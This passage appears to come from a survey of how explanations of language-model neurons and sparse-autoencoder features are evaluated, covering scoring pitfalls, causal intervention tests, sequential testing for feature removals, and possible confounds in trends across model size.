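The broad explanation is wrong about the extra token every time, but that token is one of 999 inactive tokens, so the error barely lowers balanced accuracy. The choice of test items can distort the other scores too. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the broad explanation would also get an F1 of about 0.9995, because the test would contain almost none of the tokens it gets wrong.

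Real explanations are usually too broad in a sensible way, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds to dogs, rather than through random extra labels. When Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with broader categories of this kind, they got almost the same results. They also tried the formulas on neurons whose function is known, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. On a measure of how well a score separates right explanations from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect, ordinary correlation averaged 0.88 and the version with top-activating inputs averaged 0.66. They regard passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient.

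A score can also favour methods that resemble it. When Fan and colleagues judged ways of finding BERT's neurons by the accuracy of a classifier, a method that itself trained a classifier did best. When they instead measured how far each method agreed with the others, a simple comparison of average activations did best. Agreement doesn't prove that a method is right, since several methods could make the same mistake, but the change shows how much the ranking depends on the score used.

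In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues instead looked deliberately for mistakes in the explanations of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that each explanation covers, and they put these into sentences. One neuron explained as "days of the week" didn't respond to "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activates each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered it. The explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

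Within this group, an explanation's simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with its F1 in the new test. With 300 neurons, that is hard to distinguish from zero, and any correlation would look weak when all the scores lie between 0.8 and 1. Still, a higher simulation score within this group gave no reason to expect a more accurate explanation. Some of the errors may come from vague wording. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers pasta. The researchers removed ambiguous sentences from the test, but vague explanations remain hard to score by any method.

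In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also found that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. They tested the explanations on sentences that closely resemble activating ones but don't activate the feature. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends treating every description as a hypothesis and testing it on sentences of this kind. It adds that finding the same feature in other sparse autoencoders doesn't validate its description.

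### Whether the model uses the unit

Someone could know exactly when a neuron is active without knowing what it does. To test whether explanations identify the neurons that affect a model's answers, Huang and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another. If a model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001, and a group of neurons carries the year, then copying their activations from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers tried this with numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, choosing neurons by their explanations, by their real activations, or at random. Neurons chosen by their explanations generally had no more effect than random ones, except for some related to numbers. Neurons whose real activations followed the concept had far more effect. In the first layer, the best 20% of them accounted for 80% of the whole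 layer's effect. So there were neurons that caused the behavior, but the explanations mostly failed to identify them. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

The same gap exists for methods that don't use explanations. Researchers often find the SAE features behind a behaviour by looking for activations that rise and fall with it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such evidence generally can't determine what happens when someone changes a feature. Suppose two features always have the same activation in ordinary text, and the model's output depends only on the second. A classifier given only the first will predict that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1, but the true effect is zero. More ordinary text won't correct the error, because the two features never differ in it.

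With access to the model's weights, one can calculate the effect of a small change directly:

α = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F

Here Δ is the change to the activations, F is the output, and ∇F is the output's sensitivity to each activation, which takes one extra pass through the model per prompt to compute. Guo and colleagues compared predictions of this kind with the real effects of removing single features from four language models. Among removals that had any effect, the calculation predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, while a linear probe did so in only 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no effect for features that were inactive there, which counted as wrong. The calculation is reliable only for fairly small changes. It became unreliable for most features when the researchers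 raised them to five times their highest observed activation.

Researchers who test thousands of features by removing them tend to check the results as they come in and stop when an effect appears, which produces more false positives. If they test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, they will find an effect where there is none about 14% of the time. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a poster for a 2026 workshop, proposes a test that allows for repeated checking. The test keeps a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by some factor after each removal. If the feature has no effect, that factor averages at most 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often researchers check it.

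When the method tests many features at once, each feature needs a larger stake. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 5% when selecting 100 features out of 1,000, each one needs a stake of at least 1,000 / (100 × 0.05) = 200. This works even if the features depend on one another, as SAE features do. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses the same problem for experiments that researchers adapt towards suspected failures partway through. These tests can show that a model relies on a feature, but they don't test the wording of an explanation.

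### Whether clues could create a false trend with model size

They could, at least in principle. The part of a simulation score that comes from telling excerpts apart depends on how many tokens activate a neuron. Suppose a neuron is equally active on m of the 64 tokens in each of five top excerpts and inactive in five random ones. Then

η = √(m / (128 − m)).

If neurons in a small model were typically active on 16 tokens per excerpt and those in a large model on four, η would fall from 0.38 to 0.18. A perfect simulator would score 1 on both models. But a weak simulator that recognised the right excerpts and little else would score much lower on the large model, even if every neuron in both models responded to exactly one concept. GPT-4 was a fairly weak simulator, so this could explain some of the fall in scores that OpenAI saw in larger models.

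A change of software could have a similar effect. The stored fuzzing scores average 0.838 for GPT-2 Small and 0.794 for the much larger Gemma-2-2B, but the difference may not be due to model size. The GPT-2 Small scores come from short windows centred on the peak, while the Gemma-2-2B scores come from long windows with the peak anywhere. The SAEs differ as well.

Chen did not measure any of this. Chen reports not testing comparisons between SAEs or between scoring systems, and the preprint has no series of models of different sizes scored in the same way. Huang and colleagues studied only GPT-2 XL. The sparse probes in Pythia and the counts of Rosetta neurons don't involve explanations, so the question doesn't apply to them. Researchers who do score explanations could run the simple rules and the shuffled explanations at every model size and check whether their scores change along with those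 of the real explanations. The rules take almost no computation, because they need only the stored test items and activations.
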